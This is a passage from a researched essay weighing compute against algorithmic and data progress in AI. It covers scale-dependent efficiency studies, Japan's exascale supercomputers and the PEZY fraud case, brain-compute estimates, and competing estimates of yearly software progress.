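Josephson reports an objection from Tom Davidson, whose method for measuring compute-equivalent gains appears in the first section. Davidson argues that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though they run few experiments at the scale of the largest models. Josephson answers that the meaning of "small" has changed. An experiment on a few hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips is small for a leading company, but it is large enough to reveal many compute-dependent advances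 and too expensive for most outside researchers.

The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 shows how hard it is to decide such questions from finished products. Its final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800 chips, a restricted version of the H100. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, took 30.8 million on the H100. Josephson emphasizes that DeepSeek's most effective techniques, such as its mixture-of-experts design, work best at scale. But a company short of compute trained its model with about an eleventh of the GPU-hours, so the case also supports the view that good methods can replace hardware.

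Forethought draws a different conclusion, that more compute would reduce the skill needed to discover the next important method. If nobody had invented the transformer, someone trying a clumsy version in 2026 would still find it perhaps 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, compared with 1,000 times for a good version. An advantage that large is hard to miss, but someone still has to think of trying the method.

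### Weak points in the MIT study

Epoch AI notes that the first version extrapolated its conclusions to 10^23 FLOP from experiments that covered 10^13 to 10^18 FLOP, and less than 10^17 for the LSTMs. A gap that widens over the measured range may not widen at the same rate for another five orders of magnitude. The current version still extends the curves beyond 10^22 FLOP.

Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the total gain depends on the slopes by changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed. The gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×. That range includes the 22,000× they were trying to explain, but it is wide enough to include many other numbers too. Scale-dependent changes made up most of the progress throughout the range.

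The fitted curves are precise, so most of the uncertainty lies elsewhere. For instance, better settings might make the LSTM's curve steeper, since researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly any time on scaling LSTMs. The team did test a two-layer LSTM, which did worse than the one-layer version. It cites a 2021 study of speech models by Jasha Droppo and Oguz Elibol that also found a steeper slope for transformers. Work on machine translation, however, found little difference between transformers and models that combined them with LSTMs.

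Even the changes that the team treats as independent of scale may partly depend on it. The modern transformer's exponent is 0.093 and the 2017-style one's is 0.089, a small difference that would add a factor of about 2 over seven orders of magnitude. Forethought argues that the gain from mixture-of-experts models also depends on scale. It cites one study with a gain of 7× at 10^22 FLOP and another with a gain of 20× at only 10^20 FLOP. The gain grows with compute in both studies, which supports the main thesis, but its size differs greatly between them.

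A larger omission is that the MIT team ran no experiments on data or post-training, including the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. Reinforcement learning probably does depend on scale, because a model that never solves a problem produces no successes to reinforce. Forethought finds the existing evidence suggestive but inconclusive. Epoch AI also points out that models improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent methods can't easily explain that improvement, which Epoch AI thinks more likely came from better data.

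### What counts as algorithmic progress

Steven Byrnes, who expects a different kind of AI to replace language models eventually, tried to list everything that people mean by algorithmic progress in these models. He admits that he has never trained one. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, distinguishes five kinds:

1. Improvements to the core learning algorithm, such as architectures and optimizers. Apart from the transformer itself and Hoffmann's correction, he thinks these have added less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year.
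2. Techniques that let a model handle long texts. He considers them very important but can't put a number on them.
3. Adjustments that make a training program run well on particular hardware.
4. Better data, including the outputs of larger models.
5. Changes that give a model new abilities, such as training it on human preferences or to reason at length, which he doesn't think efficiency captures well.

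The MIT experiments could hardly detect the second kind, because they trained on passages of only 128 tokens.

Byrnes thinks people often count the third kind twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed. It buys more chips, the connections between them become a problem, and the figure drops to 40%. Its engineers then bring it back to 60%. The company may regard this as a 1.5× improvement in its algorithms, but an outsider who has already counted the new chips at 60% should not count the gain again. Such gains are also limited, since no company can use more than 100% of its chips' theoretical speed. Byrnes suspects that this double counting explains part of a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that algorithms improve about fourfold a year.

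Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold difference could be the product of 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from hardware-specific adjustments and 8× from better data. He chose these numbers to show that his account can fit the total, and didn't measure them separately.

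His readers raised good objections. One listed 15 techniques in recent models that the MIT team never tested, including a version of the Muon optimizer, which the reader thought was worth about 2× on its own. A member of the MIT team replied that the study covered only developments up to the first half of 2023. Another reader argued that reinforcement learning and the problems used for it can't be credited separately, because the problems would be useless without the training method. This second kind of inseparability, between methods and data, would remain even if every gain were the same at all scales.

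If Byrnes is roughly right, the history of language models contains one very valuable idea, one serious mistake that researchers eventually corrected, and many modest improvements. That history gives less reason to expect a steady supply of good ideas, but it also shows that a single idea can make a large difference.

### What a decisive test would need

The most useful experiment would check a prediction made in advance. According to the fits above, an LSTM needs about 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP to match a 2017-style transformer trained with 10^19. If the gap stopped widening at 10^17, the LSTM would need only about 2.9 × 10^20. Even the larger run is about 0.2% of Chinchilla's training compute, so a well-funded laboratory could afford it. (Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100 chips, a model from 2017.)

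Tuning would be harder, because the experimenters would have to search for good LSTM settings at each size as carefully as for the transformer. Otherwise, a widening gap might only show that they understood one architecture better. They would also need much longer passages of text, since the two architectures differ most in how they handle distant words.

To include the effect of data, researchers could train every combination of old and new methods with old and new datasets at several levels of compute. They would need to test what the models can do, before and after the same post-training, rather than rely only on loss on a single collection of text, which would favor datasets that resemble it. If the benefit of a new method grew with compute on several datasets and on practical tasks, the case that compute and algorithms cannot be separated would no longer depend on extending two curves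 far beyond the measurements.

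## Whether exascale hardware was enough

Matsuda's assurance that the hardware would be "OK" contained two claims that later events can test: an exascale machine would exist by about 2020, and a machine of that size would be enough for general intelligence. The first was nearly right, although Saito's company contributed little to that result. The second depends on how much computation the software needs to learn, which nobody could know in 2015.

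### Saito's machine

PEZY's best result came in November 2017, when Gyoukou, a supercomputer in Yokohama that used its chips, ranked fourth in the world at about 19 petaflop/s. It had roughly 20 million small cores, about 1/5,000 of the 10^11 in Matsuda's slides.

On 5 December Tokyo prosecutors arrested Saito on suspicion that he and a colleague, Daisuke Suzuki, had padded expenses to obtain 431 million yen in government subsidies, according to The Japan Times' *Chief firm behind world's fourth-fastest supercomputer arrested Tokyo alleged fraud* (2017). WikiChip Fuse's *Japan cancels contract, kicks out 4th fastest supercomputer amid fraud charges* reports that the marine research agency housing Gyoukou ended the contract the following April and ordered the machine's removal. In July 2018 a Tokyo court gave Suzuki a suspended prison sentence for fraud involving about 653 million yen, concluding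 that he had colluded with Saito, who was still on trial, according to The Japan Times' *Ex-exec Japanese supercomputer venture gets suspended prison term* (2018).

PEZY survived and kept designing chips, but it didn't deliver the machine Saito had promised for 2020. It was far behind schedule even before the arrests. The new machine had to be about 50 times as fast as Gyoukou within three years, but the annual doubling on which Saito based his forecast would have made it only 8 times as fast. At Gyoukou's efficiency, an exascale machine would have drawn about 70 megawatts.

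### The first exascale machines

Japan came close to the 2020 date with another machine, Fugaku. The national research institute RIKEN and the computer maker Fujitsu had been developing it since 2014 as the successor to the K computer. In November 2020 it reached 442 petaflop/s on the 64-bit test, according to RIKEN's *Japan’s Fugaku retains title as world’s fastest supercomputer* (2020). That is about 42 times K's speed; Saito had promised 100 times. On a lower-precision test meant to resemble AI workloads, Fugaku reached 2.004 exaflop/s.

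TOP500's *Highlights* (2020) explains that people often introduced Fugaku as the first exascale supercomputer because of its speed in 16-bit arithmetic. It also calls Fugaku's results the first above one exaflop "for any precision on any type of hardware". This claim seems to overlook Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, which by a looser measure performed 1.8 × 10^18 operations per second while analyzing genetic data in 2018.

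In May 2022, Frontier, also at Oak Ridge, became the first machine on the TOP500 list to reach exascale in 64-bit arithmetic. China may have got there earlier. insideHPC's *Frontier Named No. 1 Supercomputer on TOP500 List* (2022) notes that by many accounts China already had two exascale systems, one running for more than a year, but had not submitted either to the list. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the TOP500 with a CPU-only supercomputer, ending El Capitan’s reign* names two such machines, OceanLight and Tianhe-3, which became known through papers entered for a supercomputing prize. Matsuda's date was therefore off by at most about two years, and perhaps by only a few months.

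| Machine | Date of result | 64-bit test (exaflop/s) | Lower-precision test (exaflop/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gyoukou, Japan | November 2017 | 0.019 | – |
| Fugaku, Japan | November 2020 | 0.442 | 2.004 |
| Frontier, United States | May 2022 | 1.102 | 6.86 |
| LineShine, China | June 2026 | 2.198 | 7.92 |

The Frontier figures come from TOP500's *Highlights* (2022). By November 2026 the TOP500 list had five exascale machines, none of them in Japan. Fugaku, in ninth place, was still Japan's fastest.

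By then the largest collections of AI hardware were in AI data centers rather than on the Top500 list. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* reports that only 27 new systems entered the November 2026 list, the fewest since it began in 1993, because so much new hardware was going to AI data centers. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* cites Epoch AI's estimate that the two largest AI data centers, SpaceX's Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, together have the equivalent of about 2.1 million Nvidia H100 chips.

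An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so these sites average roughly 10^21 FLOP/s each. That is a thousand times the exascale threshold, but the threshold refers to measured 64-bit speed, while the figure for the sites is a theoretical 16-bit speed. LineShine's lower-precision result is a fairer comparison, and the two sites still average about 130 times that speed each. A company may divide a site's chips among many jobs, so a single training run may not use all of them.

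### Comparing a machine with a brain

Matsuda's count of cores and connections left open how much work each part of a brain does. Researchers have estimated this in several ways.

One method multiplies the number of synapses by how often signals reach them. Neurons signal to each other with brief electrical pulses called spikes. Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, assumes 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and an average of 0.1 to 1 spike per second. Between 10^13 and 10^15 spikes therefore reach synapses every second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each, the whole brain takes

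10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

By this method Matsuda had plenty of room. An exascale machine could spend 10,000 operations per second on each of his 10^14 connections.

*Brain performance in TEPS* (2015), from the research project AI Impacts, instead compares how fast brains and computers communicate. It treats the brain as a network and estimates how many signals cross its connections each second. Assuming 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses and 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, it gets a range of 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14. The Graph 500 benchmark similarly measures how many links a supercomputer can follow each second in an enormous network. RIKEN reports that Fugaku followed about 1.03 × 10^14 links per second in November 2020, so by this measure it was already within the brain's estimated range.

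AI Impacts also converts its estimate into ordinary computing speed, using supercomputers measured on both kinds of test. At roughly 500 FLOP/s for every link followed per second, the brain's equivalent speed is about 10^16 to 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. But the ratio varies greatly between machines, and Fugaku's ratio of about 4,300 would raise the upper estimate to 2.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s, above Frontier's measured 64-bit speed.

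A functional comparison estimates the brain's computing power without counting synapses. It takes a part of the nervous system whose job engineers understand, estimates how much computing a program needs to do the same job, and scales up. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) used the retina, which detects edges and motion before sending signals to the brain. He compared its work to processing ten million-point images per second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions per point, so matching the retina would take 10^9 instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take 10^14 instructions per second.

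This estimate assumes that the rest of the brain does as much useful computation per unit of volume as the retina, and that Moravec's programs did everything important that a retina does. If capturing more of the retina's work took more computation, the estimate for the whole brain would rise in proportion.

In *Brain performance in FLOPS* (2015), AI Impacts found published estimates of the brain's computing performance ranging from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s. Much of the spread comes from different goals, since simulating the chemistry inside each neuron takes far more computing than doing the same tasks as a brain. Carlsmith, who considered only the tasks, thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough with the right software, and gave less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10^21.

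If Carlsmith is right, an exascale machine could probably run a program as capable as a human brain. He warns that the right software may be very hard to create, and Matsuda thought so too.

### Running a mind and training one

But knowing the speed needed to run a program isn't enough to work out how much computation its training takes. GPT-3 needs about two operations per parameter to produce a token, or 3.5 × 10^11 in total. At ten tokens per second that is 3.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s, less than most estimates for the brain. An exascale machine working at 35% of its full speed could in principle run 100,000 copies at once. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which would occupy the same machine for ten days. Training a model of the same size on ten times as much text would take ten times as much computation, but the computation needed to produce each token would be the same.

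The brain estimates would bound the computation needed for training only if the software learned as efficiently as a person. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 6 × 10^23 operations by the age of 20. An exascale machine at 35% utilization could perform as many in three weeks. But DeepMind used roughly the same amount of computation to train Chinchilla, which fell far short of the general abilities of a 20-year-old.

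This comparison also leaves out evolution, which took hundreds of millions of years to produce the brain structure that helps a newborn learn. Matsuda's team would have had to get that starting point from neuroscience or find a substitute by experiment. Any computation spent on that search would add to the three weeks.

### How long the actual training runs would take

Language models allow a more direct check because outsiders can estimate their training compute. The table is based on a machine with a peak speed of 10^18 FLOP/s and an assumed useful speed of 35% of that, or 3.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The last column applies the same percentage to a data center with a million H100s, all working on one training run.

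| Training run | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Exascale machine | A million H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 | 10 days | 14 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | 22 months | 16 hours |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 45 years | 17 days |

Epoch AI argues that developers should avoid training runs longer than about nine months. Within that limit, an exascale machine could use at most about 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train one model. That is over 25 times what GPT-3 used, but less than half of what GPT-4 used and about a sixtieth of the estimate for Grok 4.

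Better software changes these results dramatically. Suppose a developer wants a model only as good as GPT-4, but can use methods from three years later. If software progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3 each year, the total saving is 27-fold, and the exascale machine needs about 24 days instead of 22 months. At a factor of 10 a year, the saving is 1,000-fold and the run takes about 16 hours. (Both yearly rates are contested.)

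At the faster rate, three years of software progress would save as much time as replacing the exascale machine with the million H100s. The exascale machine could then train even a model as good as Grok 4 in 17 days, or in 20 months at the slower rate.

### What could change the answer

Matsuda's case is stronger at lower precision, since training doesn't need the 64-bit arithmetic that defines exascale. If training used 35% of the hardware's lower-precision speed, Frontier's 6.86 exaflop/s would reduce the GPT-4 run from 22 months to a little over three. Fugaku's 2 exaflop/s would allow about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP in nine months, more than 80% of GPT-4's total. Japan therefore had hardware in 2020 that came close, on paper, to what OpenAI later used for GPT-4. Exascale hardware still wouldn't have been enough for all later models, because a run as large as Grok 4's would take Frontier six to seven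 years even at the lower precision.

Fugaku might not have achieved 35% in practice. Its designers built it around general-purpose processors, for scientific simulation as well as AI, whereas most language-model software is written for GPUs. Making that software run well on a different type of chip takes a lot of engineering.

Storage capacity would probably have been sufficient. The parameters, the latest corrections to them and the optimizer's running averages typically take about 16 bytes per parameter, or 16 terabytes for a model with a trillion parameters. The intermediate results for the text in progress need additional space. Gyoukou alone had about 750 terabytes. Moving data between processors quickly enough is a bigger difficulty, since a processor waiting for data does no useful work. If utilization fell from 35% to 10%, training on the exascale machine would take 3.5 times as long.

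Better software may also reduce compute by a smaller factor in smaller training runs. Suppose the 27-fold saving applies to runs as large as GPT-4's, but shrinks for smaller runs as quickly as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM does in measurements by Gundlach and colleagues. The saving would then be about 12-fold, and matching GPT-4 would take 55 days instead of 24. The same adjustment to the 1,000-fold saving would raise the time from 16 hours to nearly four days, so GPT-4's level would remain within reach in both cases.

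Distillation is a more serious problem, because an organization with only an exascale machine and no access to others' large models would have no larger model to distill. If the estimate of tenfold annual progress depends on distilled models, it overstates what that organization could have achieved alone.

Developers also need compute for experiments before the final run. If the experiments took four times as much compute as the final run, the project would grow from 24 days to about four months. That seems manageable, but it covers only the work of adapting known methods to a new model, not the experiments through which the whole field discovered those methods over the three years.

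### Too small or too early

Those experiments are the main reason people can look at the same figures and disagree about Matsuda. Someone who credits compute can say that exascale hardware was too small for the methods researchers found. Companies improved their models by building clusters far larger than any in Matsuda's plan, and they used the same clusters to test which improvements worked. On this view, the later software that could make an exascale machine sufficient was developed partly by using bigger machines.

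Someone who thinks ideas were the limit can answer that if an exascale machine can reach GPT-4's level in weeks with later methods, it could have done so earlier had anyone known them. On this view, the field had a hardware overhang, meaning that its computers were already powerful enough for a result nobody yet knew how to achieve. One such machine, Fugaku, was running in 2020, and its lower-precision speed was already twice the exascale threshold.

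The second reading also requires that a team with one exascale machine could have found the later methods by itself. The transformer supports this, since its inventors used at most 64 GPUs for any one experiment. Reasoning training is a less favorable example, because OpenAI evidently needed a lot of compute to make it work well on a large model.

Matsuda wanted a machine with general intelligence, so reaching GPT-4's level would not have been success for him. Nobody knows how much training general intelligence takes. An exascale computer may prove to have been ample if a future method learns as efficiently as a person, but developers using the methods that produced GPT-4 and Grok 4 kept finding uses for much more computing power.

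## How much of past progress came from each

The rate at which software improves determines how much of past progress to credit to computation and how much to better methods and data. Published estimates of that rate range from almost no improvement to more than tenfold a year. Depending on the rate, an exascale machine using methods from three years after GPT-4 could train a model that matches GPT-4 in weeks or in hours.

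### Two ways to measure software progress

The simpler way to measure algorithmic progress is to track the least training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, used the level of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. On the ImageNet test, AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the images. Hernandez and Brown trained newer networks until each matched that accuracy, and counted the operations. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 1/44 of AlexNet's compute, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months, or grown roughly 1.7-fold a year. Moore's law would have made hardware 11 times as efficient over the same seven years.

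Small training choices affect the measured efficiency gain. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training images, and if its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. Lowering the learning rate smoothly instead of in steps often made the newer networks look two to four times as efficient. The gain also depends on the task. In machine translation, the compute needed to match a 2014 system fell 61-fold in three years, or nearly fourfold a year.

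The other way is to fit a formula to many models at once. Anson Ho of Epoch AI notes in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) that this in effect averages over many levels of performance, so nobody has to choose one. Erdil and Besiroglu did this for more than a hundred vision models in *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (2022). They found that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, or about 2.5-fold a year, compared with the 1.7-fold that Hernandez and Brown got from the same test.

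For text, Ho's team adapted Hoffmann's scaling law in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. In simplified form, their model is

loss = A/(N × e^(gt))^α + B/(D × e^(ht))^β

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and t is time in years. The rates g and h describe how quickly better software makes each parameter and each token more effective. If models from 2020 do better than models from 2016 with the same N and D, the fitted g or h is higher. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the two gains multiply. If parameters became 1.2 times as effective and tokens 2.5 times as effective in one year, the compute needed for the same performance would fall to a third.

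This approach needs a lot of data, which researchers rarely have. It also assumes that one kind of scaling law describes every model, which Ho thinks is unlikely to be exactly true.

### What the older studies found

The first broad survey, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute before most work on deep learning. It found that gains from algorithms had been 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware, which puts hardware's share of progress at between half and two thirds. Chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, and hardware seemed to explain roughly half of that gain. Go programs had improved by about one handicap stone a year, with a similar split. These figures are rough because Grace estimated what faster machines should have contributed and attributed the rest to software.

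Grace also warned that people tend to write about problems on which progress has been fast. One field she studied was Boolean satisfiability (SAT), in which a program looks for a combination of true and false values that meets a list of conditions. Performance in recent SAT competitions had risen by only 5 to 15% a year, while surveys that chose their problems in hindsight showed much faster progress.

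*Algorithmic progress in language models* recounts a later, unusually clean comparison of SAT solvers. Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider ran solvers from 2019 on hardware from around 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on hardware from 2019. The two combinations solved about the same number of problems, so 20 years of better algorithms helped about as much as 20 years of better hardware. The equivalent test for language models would require training a network from 2012 with a modern budget.

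Hernandez and Brown combined a 25-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2018 with a 300,000-fold rise in the compute used for the largest training runs, which gave a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. On a log scale, compute accounts for about 80% of that growth.

However, better chips account for only a small part of the 300,000-fold increase in compute. At one doubling every two years, Moore's law gives a factor of 8 in six years. The rest came from spending more money and running more chips in parallel. By these numbers, algorithms (a factor of 25) contributed more than better hardware alone, but far less than compute as a whole once larger budgets are included.

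For language models, the standard reference is still the 2024 study by Ho's team, which used 231 models. It found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, or fallen roughly threefold a year. Over 2014 to 2023, that rate gives the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues later tried to explain. Physical compute grew about a million-fold in the same period. Multiplying the two gives a 22-billion-fold gain, and physical compute accounts for 58% of it on a log scale.

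Ho's team also divided the improvement in text prediction using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each change's contribution over every possible order. From a 2012 network to GPT-3, larger models and more data account for 81% of the improvement and software for 19%. From the same network to a 2016 LSTM, software accounts for 41%. Across the pairs of models it compared, the team credits scaling with 60 to 95% of the improvement. Software's share shrank over time, which the team attributes mainly to faster growth in spending on compute.

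The estimate of threefold progress a year is very uncertain. The 2024 preprint gave a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months for the halving time. The conference version of *Algorithmic progress in language models* widened it to 2 to 22 months, even at a lower confidence level of 90%, so progress could have been anywhere from about 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. The 22,000-fold gain comes from extending a trend, and the researchers point out that no pair of models in their data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold.

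### Estimates since 2025

Language models soon score close to 100% on most tests, which makes it hard to compare models over long periods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines 38 tests into one scale. It assumes that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the test's difficulty. A model scores 50% when the two are equal, and its score approaches 100% as capability rises above difficulty and 0% as it falls below. Fitting this to 1,324 scores from 179 models gives GPT-4 a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 a capability of 2.09 and GPT-5 a capability of 2.65.

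To estimate software progress, they write capability as

capability = k × ln(C) + b

C is training compute, k measures how much compute helps, and b measures software quality. Meta's Llama models help estimate k because Meta trained several sizes with the same recipe within each of three generations. The average k is 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 points. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

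These numbers are reasonably consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that compute grew fivefold a year. The capability of the leading models rose by about 0.55 points a year in total, which leaves about 0.25 for compute. With k at 0.168, that corresponds to compute growing about 4.5-fold a year.

The weak point is k, which comes from only 12 models. The first two Llama generations give values of 0.18 and 0.20, but Llama 3.1 gives 0.12. A lower k means compute helps less, so more of the progress must have come from software. The estimate of software progress is therefore about 20-fold a year using Llama 3.1, but 5-fold and 4-fold using the other two. With statistical uncertainty included, the range is 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold a year. Ho and colleagues don't know why Llama 3.1 differs, and they are more suspicious of that result.

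Aaron Scher of MIRI returned to the simpler method in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*. He used models from 2023 to 2025 and an index that averages several tests. For each of several scores on the index, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed to reach a given score fell by a median of 16-fold a year, or about 60-fold in an average weighted by his own judgment. Overall, he expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

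Estimates of algorithmic progress can be very misleading when they come from a line fitted to only a few models. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, with similar performance and, by Epoch AI's estimate, about a fifth of the training compute. If efficiency kept improving fivefold every month, it would rise by a factor of about 240 million in a year. That rate is implausible, but such lines are fitted to models like these two.

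In February 2026, Ho reviewed all these estimates in Epoch AI's newsletter. His best guess was tenfold a year, counting all training compute and including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. He called the evidence "pretty shoddy" and warned that his number could change from day to day. One of his examples suggests a lower rate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU, a set of exam questions. Epoch AI used the usual relationship between compute and MMLU scores to calculate a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year.

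### Catching up and moving ahead

Scher's higher numbers measure how quickly developers can reproduce an existing capability, not how quickly software raises the limit of what anyone can build.

Suppose a company uses 10^26 FLOP to reach some capability, and a year later another company reaches it with 5 × 10^24. The compute needed to reach that capability has fallen 20-fold. But a developer who now uses 10^26 FLOP won't necessarily reach a capability that would have taken 2 × 10^27 FLOP a year earlier.

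The second company knew that the capability was attainable, may have known roughly how to attain it, and could perhaps train on the first model's answers. The first company may also have used more compute than it needed, in which case part of the apparent progress came only from eliminating that waste. None of this would help a developer trying to build something better than any existing model.

Catch-up measurements can also miss progress, because they begin only after someone has reached the chosen level. Hernandez and Brown think that simply scaling up DQN, a DeepMind system that learned Atari games, to play Go at AlphaGo's level could easily have taken a thousand times as much compute as AlphaGo, or more. If so, catch-up measurements leave out the compute that AlphaGo's design saved, because nobody trained the larger DQN. Hernandez and Brown also believe that their figure of 44 may strongly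 understate progress in image recognition, because it leaves out whatever AlexNet itself contributed.

Ho and colleagues' estimate of software progress depends on which models they follow. They get 6-fold a year from the most capable models of each period, but about 9-fold, with a range of 3 to 40, from the models with the highest software quality, whether or not they were the most capable.

The catch-up rate is the right measure for predicting when smaller developers will have today's best capabilities. Explaining what drove progress at the frontier requires estimating how much the best model would have improved if compute had stayed the same. The "Rosetta Stone" estimate is closer to that, and it suggests an improvement of around 0.3 points a year, or a little more than half of the total.

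### Compute's share

Shares of the growth in effective compute, again on a log scale, follow directly from the yearly rates. If training compute grows fivefold a year and software efficiency s-fold, then

compute's share = ln 5 / (ln 5 + ln s)

| Software progress per year | Source | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | Low end of Ho's interval, Epoch AI | 70% |
| 2.23× | Gundlach and colleagues, first version | 67% |
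| 3× | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 59% |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues | 47% |
| 10× | Ho's best guess, Epoch AI | 41% |
| 50× | High end of Ho's interval, Epoch AI | 29% |

Compute contributed more than software only if software improved by less than fivefold a year. Ho's interval includes rates well below and well above that. Uncertainty about the growth of compute matters much less because researchers know that rate better. If compute grew fourfold or sixfold a year instead of fivefold, its share in the 6× row would be 44% or 50%, respectively. People who accept the same history of training runs can therefore disagree about which route contributed more, purely because they believe different estimates of software progress.

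The estimates of 2.23 and 3 mostly describe the decade before 2024, while those of 6 and 10 give more weight to recent models. Part of the spread may therefore reflect a real acceleration, especially after reasoning models arrived. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the largest software gains grow with scale, some of the progress credited to software happened only because developers also increased compute.

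### Why the estimates could be wrong

The 2024 formula assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given time, which is clearly false. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows how this can distort the result. Companies choose how much compute and data to use, and the choice may depend on how good their methods are. If companies with the best methods also train on the most data, part of the effect of their methods will look like an effect of data, and software progress will seem slower than it was. If they instead use less data because they can win without more, software progress will seem faster than it was.

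Whitfill used the dates and dataset sizes from Ho's study to simulate how a correlation between dataset size and the unobserved quality of the software affects the standard method's estimate. He set the true progress in data efficiency at 45% a year. The standard method estimated 16.5% when the correlation was 0.5 and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact numbers depend on how much he assumed companies differ, but a moderate correlation can distort the estimate a lot.

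Whitfill also found a hint that the estimated rate of progress from better software is too high. The exponent β in the formula describes how much additional data helps. Experiments that keep the method fixed put it at about 0.37, but Ho's team got about 0.04. An exponent that is too low makes additional data look almost useless, so too much of the improvement is attributed to better software. As a first pass, Whitfill concludes that the rate may be about nine times too high. If this applied to the whole estimate of 3-fold a year, the true figure would be about 13% a year, and compute's share would be 93%.

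That is probably too extreme. Whitfill himself says the two exponents could differ for many other reasons, and Ho's team attributes the gap to the scale of the models in its data. The gap also likely arises because the team's preferred formula has no floor below which loss can't fall. Leaving out the floor also made Kaplan's exponent look smaller. According to *Algorithmic progress in language models*, adding a floor to the formula hardly changes the estimated rate of progress.

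Ho nevertheless calls the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". His main reply, in Epoch AI's newsletter, is that several approaches all give estimates of several-fold progress a year, and he doubts that this is a coincidence. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all of these approaches rely on models that companies chose to train, so they could share a bias. The Llama comparison in the "Rosetta Stone" paper is less exposed to this bias, since Meta varied the compute while keeping the training recipe the same, but it covers few models. Controlled experiments avoid the problem. The only set in the table, by Gundlach's team, gives a rate near the bottom of the range, although it tested neither data nor post-training.

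Whitfill recommends either running experiments or looking for events that changed how much compute companies used without affecting their methods, as a delayed delivery of chips might. Ho evidently agrees about experiments, since Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a November 2025 essay in which he and Whitfill call for them.

Benchmarks are another source of error. Developers can train a model specifically for well-known tests, and its scores then rise more than its usefulness. Grace made the same point in 2013 about anything easy to measure. Ho thinks this should make people only slightly more skeptical of fast progress, because models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks. The 2024 estimate is less exposed to this problem because it is based on how well models predict ordinary text, though researchers may have adopted more favorable ways of testing over time.

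Post-training could move the estimates in either direction. The 2024 study deliberately leaves it out, so it misses the gains from reasoning training and training on human preferences. Studies that use benchmark scores include some of those gains, but their compute figures mostly cover pre-training. When a developer uses a lot of compute for reinforcement learning and outsiders don't count it, the improvement looks like better software. There is too little public data on post-training compute to correct for this. Epoch AI knows of one direct estimate of the yearly rate of improvement. It comes from an Anthropic policy document and puts the rate at threefold, but Anthropic calls it informal and gives no reasoning for it.

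### Data as a third source

All these calculations treat whatever compute can't explain as software, and software includes data. Alexander Wissner-Gross, a physicist and computer scientist, thought data deserved most of the attention. In Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*, written soon after the Tokyo summit, he compared the ages of the algorithm and the dataset behind six well-known successes:

| Breakthrough | Age of the algorithm | Age of the dataset |
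|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | 10 years | 3 years |
| Deep Blue beats Kasparov at chess, 1997 | 14 years | 6 years |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 17 years | Under 1 year |
| IBM's Watson wins at *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 20 years | 1 year |
| GoogLeNet classifies images, 2014 | 25 years | 4 years |
| DeepMind's Atari player, 2015 | 23 years | 2 years |

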